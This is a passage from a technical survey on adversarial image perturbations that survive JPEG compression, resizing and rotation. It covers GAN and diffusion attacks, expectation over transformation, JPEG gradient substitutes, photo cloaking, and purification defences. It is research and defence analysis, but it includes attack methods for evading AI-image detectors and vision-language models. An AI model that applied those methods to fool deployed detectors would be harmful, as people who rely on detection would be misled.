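L-BFGS is an early attack that, like Carlini-Wagner, searches for the smallest successful change. The iterative attack uses momentum, and its budget of 0.1 allows clearly visible changes of about 25 grey levels.

The deep image prior's perturbations survived JPEG compression far more often than Carlini-Wagner's, but participants judged them more visible in 78% of responses. They also survived small rotations better. Rotating an image by at most 0.1 degrees moves each pixel by at most about 0.3 pixels, yet it cut Carlini-Wagner's success rate on VGG-19 from 100% to 37%, while the deep image prior's fell only to 97%. With rotations of up to 0.5 degrees, the rates were 5% for Carlini-Wagner and 45% for the deep image prior.

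It is unclear how much of this is due to the prior, because the attacks did not have equal budgets. With κ at zero, Carlini-Wagner looks for the smallest change that puts the wrong class ahead, and its loss does not reward a larger lead. The deep image prior's loss does reward one, because it keeps falling until the classifier is fully confident in the wrong class. As in the earlier cat example, a larger perturbation can survive processing that undoes a smaller one of the same shape.

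The iterative attack, for example, has no image prior, but its survival on VGG-19 rose from 11% to 99% when its budget grew from the smallest effective value to 0.1. A fair test would raise κ or the budget of the other attacks until their perturbations matched the deep image prior's in L2 size or in visibility to viewers, before compressing all the images.

DeepFool fits least well with the claim that natural-looking perturbations are more likely to survive. It also has no prior, yet viewers usually found its perturbations less visible than the deep image prior's, and on VGG-19 they survived almost as often, at 57% compared with 63%. The gap was wider on GoogLeNet. But only DeepFool was free to produce any wrong label, which is easier than reaching a randomly chosen class. A survival rate of 57% is also surprising for an attack that stops just past the decision boundary, and Gittings and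 colleagues do not explain it.

The visibility figures also need care. Carlini-Wagner and L-BFGS have similar aims and survived about equally badly, yet the share of responses in which viewers saw no difference from the deep image prior was 5% for one and 52% for the other. Gittings and colleagues suggest that the loss of fine detail in the rebuilt photograph may have influenced the responses. If so, some viewers noticed a slight blur rather than the part of the perturbation that fools the classifier. Also showing viewers a version of each photograph rebuilt without the misclassification term would separate the two effects.

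Gittings and colleagues also used the network to make visible stickers, which can change a small area of the picture by any amount. In the same paper's one comparison at equal size, where stickers covered the same share of the image, those made with the deep image prior fooled the classifiers about as often as those from an existing method without it. This test did not involve JPEG compression, so it provides little evidence about survival, but it gives no sign that the prior itself makes an attack stronger.

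### Searching inside a trained generator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is trained on photographs. Its generator turns a short list of random numbers, the latent code z, into a picture, while a second network learns to distinguish these pictures from real ones. After training, nearly every typical z produces a fairly realistic picture. Many GANs also let the user choose a class, such as "mushroom".

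Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, describe how an attacker can use this, in a method that Song and colleagues introduced in 2018. The attacker asks the generator G for class y and searches for a z that makes the classifier f do badly on the result:

maximise over z: loss(f(G(z, y)), y).

The attacker changes the generator's input z, so the pixels can change only in ways the generator has learned. Researchers call the resulting images unrestricted adversarial examples because the attack sets no limit on how much the pixels can change.

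A picture can stay plausible while its pixels change a lot. Suppose the search turns part of a mushroom's cap from brown to cream, changing 60 by 60 pixels by 100 grey levels in each colour. The L-infinity distance is 100/255, about 0.39, and the L2 distance is about 41. Static of 8 grey levels over the whole 224 by 224 picture has an L2 distance of 12.2. A viewer would notice the static before suspecting the cap, since mushrooms come in both colours.

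Many of these pictures also fall outside the definition of an adversarial perturbation, because there may be no original photograph to perturb. The closest equivalent is the picture the generator would have made from the same z without the attack, and the two can differ greatly.

Attacks that don't limit pixel changes are useful against defences that assume a limit. Dai and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 greyscale images. After the network had undergone adversarial training on small perturbations, an ordinary iterative attack succeeded on 20.8% of images, the GAN search on 75.1%, and AdvDiff, their own method, on 86.5%.

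In a GAN search, however, a small step can change what the picture shows, because the latent code z is short. The generator is also trained only on random codes, and the search can push z to values that were rare or absent in training. Dai and colleagues report that this produces distorted pictures and pictures of the wrong object.

### Steering a diffusion model

To train a diffusion model, a program adds more and more noise to photographs until only noise is left, and the model learns to reverse the process. It makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. Defenders use the same ability to clean perturbed images.

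AdvDiffuser, a method from 2023, takes an existing diffusion model and adds a small adversarial perturbation each time the model removes some noise, according to *Deceptive Diffusion* (2024). The next denoising step can smooth away parts of the perturbation that do not look like a photograph. Dai and colleagues point out that the model also removes some of the attack, so the attacker needs stronger perturbations, which reduce image quality.

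AdvDiff scales the push to the noise at each step. If xₜ₋₁ is the partly cleaned picture, a the wrong label and σₜ² the variance of the noise at that step, the new picture is

x*ₜ₋₁ = xₜ₋₁ + σₜ² · s · ∇ log p(a | xₜ₋₁),

where the gradient is the direction that makes the classifier's probability for a rise fastest, and s sets the strength. The diffusion model meanwhile keeps aiming for the true class y. If the finished picture does not fool the classifier, AdvDiff changes the starting noise in the direction that would have helped and runs the process again. The pushes do little in the early steps, because an ordinary classifier cannot read a picture that is mostly static.

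Dai and colleagues made images to fool ResNet-50 and then tested them against defences. One defence resizes and pads each image at random, and another stores colours with fewer bits. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks with a pixel budget of 8/255, serves as the comparison:

| Attack | ResNet-50, no defence | Random resizing and padding | Fewer bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 95.1% | 20.6% | 19.8% |
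| GAN search | 96.8% | 14.2% | 13.1% |
| AdvDiffuser | 95.4% | 15.4% | 11.4% |
| AdvDiff, targeted | 99.8% | 17.4% | 15.8% |
| AdvDiff, untargeted | 99.5% | 56.8% | 52.6% |

Most of the generated images survived no better than ordinary perturbations, and often slightly worse. Dai and colleagues do not say whether they tested these two defences with ResNet-50 itself, so some of the drop may come from a change of network. They did not test JPEG.

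Only the untargeted version of AdvDiff survived well. It pushes the image away from the true class instead of towards a particular wrong one, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this lowers image quality. If the image also looks less like its true class, a classifier's failure to assign that class is less clearly an error.

Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, offer an explanation for why the others survive poorly. An ordinary classifier responds to tiny changes, so its gradient leads to the nearest error, which is usually very close to a normal picture. The diffusion model pulls the picture towards natural images while the gradient adds just enough to cross the boundary, so the result is a new picture with an ordinary small perturbation on top. In their example, the pictures made with and without the classifier's gradient barely differ. This fits Dai and colleagues'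 description of AdvDiff's changes as imperceptible and concentrated along the mushroom's outline.

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, build a defence on much the same view. They argue that unrestricted examples, like pixel perturbations, lie close to the boundary between classes, so small changes to the pixels can undo both. Converting AutoAttack's images to whole-number colour values from 0 to 255 undid about 38% of them.

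NatADiff tries to avoid the small perturbation. Before computing the gradient, it averages the classifier's scores over several transformed copies of the picture. Fine patterns that work only in one exact position then contribute little. It also changes what the diffusion model aims for. If v_y is the direction towards pictures of the true class and v_both the direction towards pictures that contain both classes, the model follows

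(1 − μ) · ω · v_y + μ · ρ · v_both,

where ω and ρ set the strengths and μ, which was 0.2, sets how far the picture leans towards the mixture. To turn a burger into a "banana", for example, the attacker asks partly for a burger and partly for "banana and burger".

The idea comes from photographs that classifiers get wrong with no attacker involved. A network that has learned to associate sharks with the sea may fail on a shark lying on sand. Different networks often learn the same shortcut, so they make the same mistake.

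Collins and colleagues made 2,000 images per experiment and tested them on nine networks. When they attacked ResNet-50, the untargeted version fooled it 99.3% of the time and the other eight networks 64% of the time on average. AdvDiff's kind of guidance fooled the other eight 39% of the time on average, and a standard iterative attack 7%, barely above the 6% error rate on clean photographs.

Classifiers may find generated pictures harder than photographs, so the 6% is not the right baseline for them. The targeted version of AdvDiff's guidance had an average success rate of between 31% and 34% on networks it had not attacked, whether the guidance came from ResNet-50, Inception v3 or a large vision transformer. Because the rate depends so little on the attacked network, it may largely reflect mistakes that classifiers make on this diffusion model's pictures anyway. Testing pictures made without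 any guidance would settle this.

Collins and colleagues also compared their images with ImageNet-A, a collection of unmodified photographs that classifiers get wrong. They used the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the statistics of two image collections differ in a network's representation, so lower values mean closer matches. With ResNet-50, the targeted NatADiff images scored 77.3 and those from targeted AdvDiff guidance scored 92.4, so the NatADiff images were closer to the ImageNet-A photographs. The untargeted NatADiff images, which worked much better on other networks, scored 95.9, slightly worse than the 92.7 for untargeted AdvDiff guidance.

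*Deceptive Diffusion* trains a new diffusion model on perturbed images, so that the model produces adversarial images with its normal procedure. The classifier's accuracy on these generated images falls in proportion to the perturbed share of the training data. Someone who slips perturbed images into a training set could therefore cause others to build such a generator without knowing it.

### When the true label changes

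A pixel budget almost always preserves the true label. If no colour value changes by more than 8 steps, a photograph of a burger still shows a burger. Without a budget, an attack can succeed by drawing something else. For example, if the attacker asks for a burger but the generator draws a banana, the usual success rate counts the classifier's correct answer, "banana", as an error.

Collins and colleagues avoid the problem in their formal definition, under which an image x is adversarial if f(x) ≠ O(x), where f(x) is the classifier's label and O(x) is the label a perfect human judge would give. In practice, experimenters usually compare f(x) with the class they requested from the generator, which matches O(x) only if the generator produced an image of that class.

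Dai and colleagues checked this for MNIST by showing 20 people 50 digits from the GAN search and 50 from AdvDiff and asking them to mark any that had turned into a different digit. People marked a digit as changed in 425 of the 1,000 judgements for the GAN search and 102 of the 1,000 for AdvDiff. If the same shares apply to all the successful attacks, the GAN search's success rate on LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, falls from 88.5% to about 51%, and AdvDiff's from 94.2% to about 85%.

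They did not repeat the check on ImageNet, where the survival figures come from. They relied instead on automatic measures of image quality, which can reflect whether a picture is sharp and typical of photographs but not whether it still shows a mushroom.

The problem matters most for the attacks that seem most robust. If a picture really contains a banana, JPEG compression and resizing will not remove it, and most classifiers will find it. High survival and agreement among many networks are therefore expected if the label has changed, but also if the picture still shows a burger against a misleading background. Telling these cases apart in the results for untargeted AdvDiff and for NatADiff requires human labels. NatADiff is especially open to doubt because it deliberately mixes in the wrong class, although it is meant to stop while people would still see the original one. Collins and colleagues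 report that visible flaws inflated the success rate of their targeted attack on the large vision transformer.

A useful check would be to ask people to name the main object in each image without telling them which class the attacker had requested, and to allow "both" and "can't tell" as answers. Only images that most people still label with the original class would count as successes, before and after compression. The same people should label images generated without the attack, because a generator sometimes draws the wrong object even then.

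## Optimising a perturbation to survive processing

A perturbation may also survive because the attacker allowed for the processing while making it. The attacker compresses or resizes each candidate, checks how the classifier responds to the result, and adjusts the candidate until the error persists. If this explains survival, a perturbation does not need to be smooth or look like a photograph. The low-frequency boundary attack of Guo and colleagues does not show whether survival comes from smoothness or from allowing for the processing, because its perturbations were smooth and every query passed through the defence.

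### Averaging over transformations

The general method is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. An ordinary targeted attack looks for an image x′ that maximises log P(y | x′), where P is the classifier's probability for the attacker's chosen class y. EOT maximises an average instead:

E [ log P(y | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ].

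Here t is a transformation drawn at random from a set T, E is the average over those draws, d is a distance and λ is its weight. At each step the attack draws several transformations, computes the gradient through each one and moves the image along the average gradient. The formula penalises large changes but has no term that favours natural-looking ones.

Athalye and colleagues tested EOT on 1,000 ImageNet images with Inception v3 and random target classes. The transformations in their set T rescaled each image by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotated it by up to 22.5 degrees in either direction, shifted it, changed its brightness and added noise. Over 1,000 new random transformations of each image, the classifier assigned the attacker's target class 96.4% of the time on average. In tests by Gittings and colleagues, rotations of at most half a degree cut the success rate of an ordinary Carlini-Wagner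 attack to 5% on one network. The two studies used different networks and budgets, but those differences are probably too small to explain the gap.

They also used EOT to colour two 3D-printed objects. The classifier labelled a turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs and a baseball "espresso" in 59 of 100. The attack modelled the printer, the lighting and the camera only roughly, so T did not have to match the real processing exactly. But EOT does not guarantee that a perturbation will work under transformations outside T, and a wider T generally requires a larger perturbation.

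### Giving JPEG's rounding a slope

EOT needs the slope of every transformation. Rotation and resizing are easy because each new pixel is a weighted sum of old ones. JPEG is harder because it rounds. With a quantisation step of 50, coefficients of 10 and 10.1 both become 0, so the slope is zero. At 25 the output jumps to 50, so the slope is undefined. An attacker who follows slopes through real JPEG compression therefore can't tell which way to change the image.

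This makes the perturbations harder to find but does not remove them. *Keep It Real* (2025) notes that many defences of this kind fail once attackers approximate or smooth the gradients.

In 2017 Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, replaced the rounding with

round(x) + (x − round(x))³,

where x is the coefficient divided by its step. The result is never more than 0.125 from true rounding, and its slope is 3(x − round(x))². With a step of 50, a coefficient of 28 gives x = 0.56 and a slope of 0.58, while a coefficient of 5 gives x = 0.1 and a slope of only 0.03. The attack therefore works mainly on coefficients near a rounding threshold, where a small push can change the rounded value.

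*JPEG Inspired Deep Learning* (2024) describes another substitute for rounding, random noise as wide as the quantisation step. The straight-through estimator instead rounds exactly when it computes the image, but treats the slope of the rounding function as 1 when it computes the gradient.

Shin and Song attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, then compressed the results with an ordinary JPEG encoder. One version of the attack optimised through a single quality setting. Another combined four versions of the classifier, one without compression and three with JPEG at quality 75, 50 and 25, and gave more weight to whichever version the attack was fooling least. These are the results for the targeted iterative attack:

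| Budget | Optimised for | Average L2 size | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7/255 | No JPEG | 3.89 | 99.2% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 7/255 | Quality 25 | 4.11 | 1.3% | 3.3% | 14.2% | 64.5% |
| 7/255 | All four | 4.41 | 97.2% | 90.5% | 84.2% | 69.1% |
| 9/255 | No JPEG | 4.75 | 98.3% | 25.5% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 9/255 | Quality 75 | 4.82 | 72.3% | 94.6% | 6.0% | 0.7% |
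| 9/255 | All four | 5.33 | 98.5% | 96.3% | 93.4% | 82.9% |

At the same L-infinity budget, optimising for all four versions made the perturbation 12–13% larger in L2, but this does not explain the difference in survival. The combined attack at 7/255 produced smaller perturbations by both measures than the ordinary attack at 9/255, yet it succeeded on 84.2% of images at quality 50, compared with 1.8% for the ordinary attack. Neither attack had a rule about smoothness or natural images. This is strong evidence that optimisation alone can make a perturbation survive compression, at least for one network and known quality settings.

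The combined attack has a smaller advantage when an ordinary perturbation is already strong enough to survive compression. With the untargeted one-step attack at 3/255, accuracy at quality 25 was 35.4% after the ordinary attack and 15.0% after the combined one. At 9/255, the figures were 16.9% and 7.9%.

### Overfitting to one codec or resizing method

The perturbations made for quality 25 worked on only 1.3% of images when the images were not compressed, so a perturbation that survives severe processing can fail under milder processing.

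JPEG's rounding suggests why. In the earlier example, a perturbation raised one of the photograph's coefficients from 20 to 28, and rounding with a step of 50, the step for the finest pattern at quality 75, enlarged this change to 50. At quality 70 the step is 59 and both values round to 0. At quality 85 it is 30 and both round to 30, so the change disappears at either setting. A perturbation optimised for one setting can rely on many roundings like the first, which another setting undoes.

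Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos (2025), in *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization*, found the same weakness with the Carlini-Wagner attack. They compared the ordinary attack with one that optimises through JPEG at a fixed quality, and with one that queries the target system once per image and searches for a suitable quality:

| Attack | Average distortion | Quality 70 | Quality 80 | Quality 90 |
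|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.067 | 6.1% | 10.9% | 22.1% |
| With JPEG at a fixed quality | 0.068 | 13.1% | 66.4% | 11.5% |
| With a search over qualities | 0.121 | 64.2% | 66.2% | 66.3% |

The fixed setting raised success at quality 80 sixfold with almost no extra distortion, but at quality 90 it did worse than the ordinary attack. The search worked at all three qualities, but with nearly 1.8 times the distortion. This extra distortion brought no gain at quality 80, so its only benefit was to cover the other settings. The search also adapts to the system under attack, so these figures don't necessarily mean that one image survives at all three qualities. Soares de Souza and colleagues leave a full comparison with Shin and Song's combined method, and tests on formats such as JPEG2000, to later work.

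An attacker's simulation of JPEG may also differ from the real codec at the same quality number. In *Neural Imaging Pipelines* (2019), JPEG simulated inside a neural network gave about the same PSNR at quality 50 as the standard codec did at quality 80. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) uses data to choose the quality setting for its simulation of a social network's processing, because the simulation's accuracy depends largely on that setting.

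Resizing routines cause the same problem. If software keeps every second pixel in each direction, the other three quarters of the pixels never reach the classifier, and their gradients are zero. An attack optimised through this routine changes only the pixels that remain. Those changes survive this routine completely, but a routine that averages each 2 by 2 square would cut their strength to a quarter.

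### Protecting personal photographs

DreamBooth can fine-tune, or further train, an existing image generator to depict a particular person using only 4 to 8 photographs. To protect the person, the owner of the photographs can add a perturbation before publishing them. The perturbation is meant to disrupt this training, but it has to survive the compression that websites apply.

*MetaCloak-JPEG* (Fardin, Alam and colleagues, 2026) combines EOT with a straight-through JPEG layer. At each of 200 steps, the program briefly trains a copy of the generator on the protected photographs. It then draws four random transformations, mostly JPEG alone or JPEG combined with blurring, flipping or cropping, and changes the photographs in the direction that makes the generator do worse. The JPEG quality range starts at 95 and widens to 50–95 over the first half of the steps, because heavy rounding at the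 start would make the gradients too noisy.

Fardin and colleagues measured protection by the generator's denoising loss, which is its error when it tries to recover a photograph from a noisy copy. A higher loss should mean better protection. They compared their method with PhotoGuard, an earlier system, at the same budget of 8/255:

| JPEG quality | Unprotected | PhotoGuard | MetaCloak-JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
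| 100 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| 95 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 90 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| 85 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 80 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 75 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 70 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| 60 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.34 |

MetaCloak-JPEG had the highest loss at every quality, averaging 0.125 more than PhotoGuard. But the test used only four faces, and each figure averages eight random draws, with a standard deviation of 0.13 to 0.18 for MetaCloak-JPEG. The loss for unprotected photographs also varies by as much as 0.12 between settings, with no clear pattern. The consistent lead suggests a real advantage on these four faces, but its size is uncertain. Fardin and colleagues have not yet tested whether a higher loss stops DreamBooth from learning a face.

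Their separate survival score, which compares the perturbation's direction and size before and after compression, reached 91.3%. The protective effect survived much less well. The loss was 0.36 above that of unprotected photographs at quality 100, but only 0.12 above on average at the other eight settings.

The protected photographs had a PSNR of 32.7 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of 5.9 grey levels. Fardin and colleagues call the change imperceptible because the PSNR exceeds a common threshold of 28 decibels. However, they allowed each value to change by at most 8 grey levels, and changing every value by that much would still give 30.1 decibels, so any perturbation within their limit would have passed this test.

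They also describe their method as the first to make perturbations robust to JPEG by passing gradients through compression. Shin and Song had done this in 2017, although with a different approximation and for a different purpose.

### Does optimisation lead to low frequencies?

Fardin and colleagues report that their perturbation's energy lies in low and middle frequencies. If so, an attacker may not need a smoothness rule, because optimising through JPEG would produce a smooth perturbation anyway. Their evidence is an example spectrum, which they do not compare with one from the same attack run without JPEG.

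Blurring and careful resizing should produce this effect. Suppose software replaces each 4 by 4 square with its average. All 16 pixels in a square then affect the classifier equally, so they have the same slope, and an attack that starts from a zero perturbation changes them all by the same amount. The resulting perturbation consists of flat tiles, much like those that Ilyas and colleagues imposed to save queries. Similarly, calculating slopes through a blur smooths them.

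With JPEG, the effect depends on the function that replaces rounding. Under Shin and Song's formula, a coefficient that is small compared with its quantisation step has a slope near zero. Most fine patterns in smooth parts of a photograph have small coefficients and large steps, so the attack tends to change them little. By comparison, a coefficient equally likely to fall anywhere between two rounding points has an average slope of 0.25. The attack therefore favours lower frequencies and texture, where a perturbation is also likely to survive. This preference comes partly from JPEG's quantisation table, which reflects some knowledge of human vision, so the attacker uses that knowledge without having to specify it as a prior.

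The straight-through estimator lacks this preference. It treats the slope of rounding as 1, so dividing by the step and multiplying by it cancel out, as do the DCT and its inverse. In the JPEG layer that Fardin and colleagues describe, the generator's slopes therefore return to the pixels unchanged and carry no information about which frequencies JPEG will erase. Compression still affects the attack, because the program calculates those slopes at the compressed image. But any shift to low frequencies could equally come from the blurring in their set of transformations, or from the generator itself. Running the attack with and without the JPEG layer would help separate these causes, and Fardin and colleagues list such a test as future work.

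The thesis *Adversarial Attacks and Defense based on JPEG Coefficients* finds that perturbing middle frequencies, rather than low ones, gives the most success for a given perceived distance, especially when the defence uses JPEG.

*Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) tries to make images useless for training a classifier by adding perturbations spread over all frequencies. Classifiers trained on these images stayed close to random guessing even after JPEG compression at many quality levels combined with a low-pass filter. The perturbations probably survive because enough of them remains in whichever frequencies the processing leaves. The result may not carry over to ordinary attacks, which aim to cause one wrong label rather than spoil a classifier's training.

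### AI-image detectors and vision-language models

AI-image detectors estimate whether a generative model made a picture, whereas perturbation detectors look for signs of tampering. Perturbations can mislead AI-image detectors as they mislead other classifiers. In *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024) tested four AI-image detectors with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attacker had no access to the detectors and optimised on substitute models. The strongest attack applied random transformations such as resizing at every step, as EOT does.

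Mavali and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen generated image a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 50%. Averaged over the detectors, AUROC was 87.5% without the attack and about 0% with it. They then blurred the images, halved their width and height, compressed them at JPEG quality 20 and added noise. After this processing, AUROC was 66.6% without the attack and 28.2% with it. The attack still made the detectors worse than guessing, but it lowered AUROC by 38 points instead of 87, so heavy processing removed more than half of its effect.

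*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026) studies a different kind of detector, based on reconstruction error. Some image generators contain an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. The autoencoder rebuilds the generator's own pictures more accurately than real photographs, so these detectors treat a low error as a sign of a generated image. The perturbation raises the error. In a test on 300 generated and 100 real images, AUROC fell to 50% or below at perturbation budgets of about 3/255 to 4/255.

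JPEG compression at quality 90 and mild blur each slightly improved the detection of perturbed images, but stronger processing removed this benefit. Neither attack optimised through JPEG or blur or used a rule about natural images, so perturbations can survive without these measures. But the detectors also became less accurate on unperturbed images as the processing grew stronger. A low AUROC after heavy compression may therefore be due more to evidence lost from the image than to a surviving perturbation.

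*The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) includes resizing, compression and screenshot-like distortions in the attack, and confines the changes to bands like those in memes. It reports that generated images still pass as real at high rates, and concludes that tests on clean images greatly overstate how robust AI-media detectors are.

Results for vision-language models are fewer and less favourable to the attacker. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) tested its perturbed images on Qwen-VL and found that mild JPEG compression, or shrinking them to 90% of their original size, removed almost all of their effect. A first test on CLIP suggests that the full-spectrum perturbations can also disrupt the training of a vision-language model. Earlier perturbations of the same kind caused only small drops in accuracy.

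### Comparing optimisation with image priors

To find out whether including the processing in the optimisation matters more for survival than a natural-looking shape, experimenters could make four perturbations of each image: one optimised with an image prior, one with the processing, one with both and one with neither. All four should use the same network, target class and loss, including the same κ, the lead required for the wrong class.

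Perturbations being compared should match in size, measured either by both L-infinity and L2 or by how noticeable they are to viewers. Comparing success rates at several sizes would be better still, because using a prior may require a larger perturbation, and covering many transformations usually does.

The order of processing has to be the same too. In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) compress the image first and perturb it afterwards. They argue that compression brings the clean image closer to a wrong class, so a smaller perturbation is then enough to change the classification, whereas compression after the attack can remove part of the perturbation. Only compressing after the attack tests whether the perturbation survives. Their results also show why the size of the perturbation matters. On CIFAR-10, a one-step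 attack lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 18.7% on ordinary images and 13.1% on compressed ones, but the PSNR values were 24.2 and 29.7 decibels, so the images were not equally distorted.

Every test needs unperturbed images that have gone through the same processing, so that errors caused by compression alone do not count as survival. Testers should record the codec, quality setting, colour treatment and resizing routine.

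Tests should include some processing that the attacker did not anticipate, since a prior is most likely to help there. Shin and Song's perturbations for quality 75 rarely survived quality 50, while the low-frequency perturbations of Sharma and colleagues survived four defences that the attacker had not included in the optimisation. The experiments used different networks and budgets, so they don't settle the question, but they suggest that smoothness is most useful when the attacker does not know how the image will be processed.

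## Removing perturbations with a model of natural images

Blur and JPEG compression follow fixed rules that mostly ignore what a picture shows. A defender can instead use a model of natural images to replace each input with a similar but more plausible image before classification. This method, called purification, relies on the same regularities that attackers use. Some purifiers assume that photographs are sparse, and others use networks trained on photographs.

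### What a projection removes

Let M be the set of images that the defender's model treats as plausible. An ideal purifier projects the input y onto M, which means that it returns the closest plausible image:

P(y) = the z in M that minimises ‖y − z‖.

Suppose the original photograph x is in M, and M is nearly flat around x, as a large sphere looks flat from close up. Any perturbation d is then the sum of a part d₁ that runs along M and a part d₂ at right angles to it. Moving along M leads to other plausible images, so the projection keeps d₁ and removes d₂:

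P(x + d) = x + d₁.

The error survives only if the push from d₁ alone exceeds the classifier's margin.

As a crude example, let M be the set of 224 by 224 pixel images whose frequencies all lie in the 28 by 28 corner of the DCT table. Static has 1/64 of its energy there, so projecting onto M shrinks static of 8 grey levels to about 1. The soft blotches from earlier sections lie entirely inside the corner, so projection leaves them unchanged.

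This M would also blur every photograph. A sparse model is more flexible, because each photograph keeps its own large coefficients, wherever they are in the table. Soft thresholding, one way to apply such a model, moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and sets any coefficient smaller than that amount to zero. With a threshold of 0.12, coefficients of 0.02 and 0.07 both become 0, so a perturbation that adds 0.05 to the first disappears. But 0.50 becomes 0.38 and 0.55 becomes 0.43, so the same perturbation survives in full on a large coefficient.

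Natural-looking perturbations should therefore resist purification better than static does, as long as the finished image is plausible under the defender's model. A perturbation that looks natural only by itself is not enough, since a good model should reject the double exposure described earlier. A stricter model removes more, and a perfect one would leave only errors on images that could be real photographs, which no purifier of this kind can correct.

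### Sparse recovery

The Compressive Recovery Defense, which Dhaliwal and Hambrook extended from work published in 2018, treats the input as a sparse image plus a perturbation:

y = F x̂ + e,

where x̂ is the list of DCT coefficients, F turns them into pixels and e is the perturbation. The defence assumes that k coefficients hold most of the image, that the classifier still works on an image rebuilt from those k, and that e stays within a known budget. To help with the second assumption, Dhaliwal and Hambrook also trained their classifiers on rebuilt images.

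The guarantee is most useful when the attacker changes only a few pixels. The program searches for k coefficients and t changed pixels that together explain the input. If k times t is small enough compared with the number of pixels, the error in the recovered coefficients is at most a constant times the size of the image's remaining coefficients, plus an amount that shrinks with each round. Larger pixel changes only increase the number of rounds needed. The limit on k times t is so strict that Dhaliwal and Hambrook had to enlarge 32 by 32 images to 125 by 125 to meet it for a single changed pixel with k = 275.

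With an L2 budget of η, the program picks the image within η of the input whose coefficients have the smallest L1 norm. If the original is exactly sparse, the result is at most 6η from it by the theorem. This doesn't guarantee any improvement, because the perturbed image was already within η of the original. A tighter bound of 2η holds even without sparsity, because the original and the recovered image both lie within η of the input.

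The L-infinity bound is 6√k · η₂, where η₂ is a cap on the perturbation's largest DCT coefficient. In a 32 by 32 channel, static of 8 grey levels typically has a largest coefficient of about 27. Brightening the channel evenly by 8 grey levels gives a single nonzero coefficient of 256, which makes the bound more than nine times looser. The guarantee is weakest for perturbations that are sparse in the DCT, which is consistent with the projection argument.

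These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Clean | Perturbed | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 77.4% | 0.0% | 71.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner, few pixels | 84.9% | 8.7% | 83.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 84.9% | 8.7% | 72.3% |
| DeepFool | 84.9% | 7.7% | 71.6% |
| Basic iterative, about 4/255 | 84.9% | 7.4% | 49.4% |

Recovery worked least well against the iterative attack, whose perturbations could be about seven times as large in L2 norm as those of the L2 attacks. None of these attacks accounted for the recovery step. Dhaliwal and Hambrook argue that building an attack that did would be "non-trivial", but people could have said the same about JPEG compression before Shin and Song designed an attack that accounted for it.

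The defence in *Robust width* (Peck and Goossens, 2024) takes the image's Fourier transform, which, like the DCT, describes the image as a sum of waves. It discards 8–24% of the coefficients at random, with the percentage depending on the classifier. It then looks for an image that fits the remaining coefficients and is sparse in wavelets or in shearlets, which are elongated patterns suited to edges. Each round corrects the mismatch with the kept coefficients and applies soft thresholding. The defence needs no training and takes 26 to 64 rounds.

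If the perturbation has an L2 size of at most ε, the distance between the recovered image and the original is at most

2ε/α + 4ρE.

E measures how far the original is from being sparse, and α and ρ describe the random deletion. The bound is smaller than ε only if α exceeds 2. But the proof for random Fourier coefficients covers only α below 1/3, where the bound's first term alone is more than 6ε.

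An α above 2 also appears impossible for this defence. The "robust width" condition requires an image to be far from sparse if its length after the deletion is at most α times the original. Deleting coefficients never makes an image longer, so with α at 1 or above the condition would apply to every image, including the sparse ones that the method depends on. Peck and Goossens leave open whether a better theorem could relax the requirement, so for now the case for the defence rests on its results.

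They tested it on ImageNet with several classifiers. This table compares the best of them, a WideResNet, with an adversarially trained transformer:

| Attack | Budget | WideResNet with recovery | Adversarially trained transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the defended system | 8/255 | 58.0% | 59.2% |
| Queries to the defended system | 16/255 | 57.1% | 32.5% |
| Queries to the defended system | 32/255 | 51.1% | 9.7% |
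| Made on a substitute model | 8/255 | 37.0% | 33.2% |
| Made on a substitute model | 16/255 | 37.2% | 3.9% |
| Made on a substitute model | 32/255 | 37.3% | 0.0% |
| Full access | 4/255 | 53.5% | 59.6% |

On clean images, the WideResNet with recovery scored 71–73% and the transformer scored 78–80%. The WideResNet with recovery did far better against large perturbations, but the transformer had been trained only for perturbations of 4/255.

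Some of the results are puzzling. The attack on a substitute model lowered accuracy more than the attack that could query the defended system. Peck and Goossens attribute this to the weakness of the query attack. Accuracy under the substitute attack also stayed at 37% while the perturbation budget quadrupled. The full-access attack was tested only at 4/255, so it is unclear whether knowing the defence made the attack stronger. Running the substitute attack at 4/255 would help, because if accuracy fell below the 53.5% measured under the full-access attack, that attack can't have exploited knowledge of the defence effectively.

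### Codecs that invent detail

A learned codec replaces JPEG's fixed arithmetic with neural networks. An encoder network turns the image into a smaller set of numbers, the program rounds them, and a decoder network turns the rounded numbers back into an image. Training minimises

rate + λ · distortion − β · realism.

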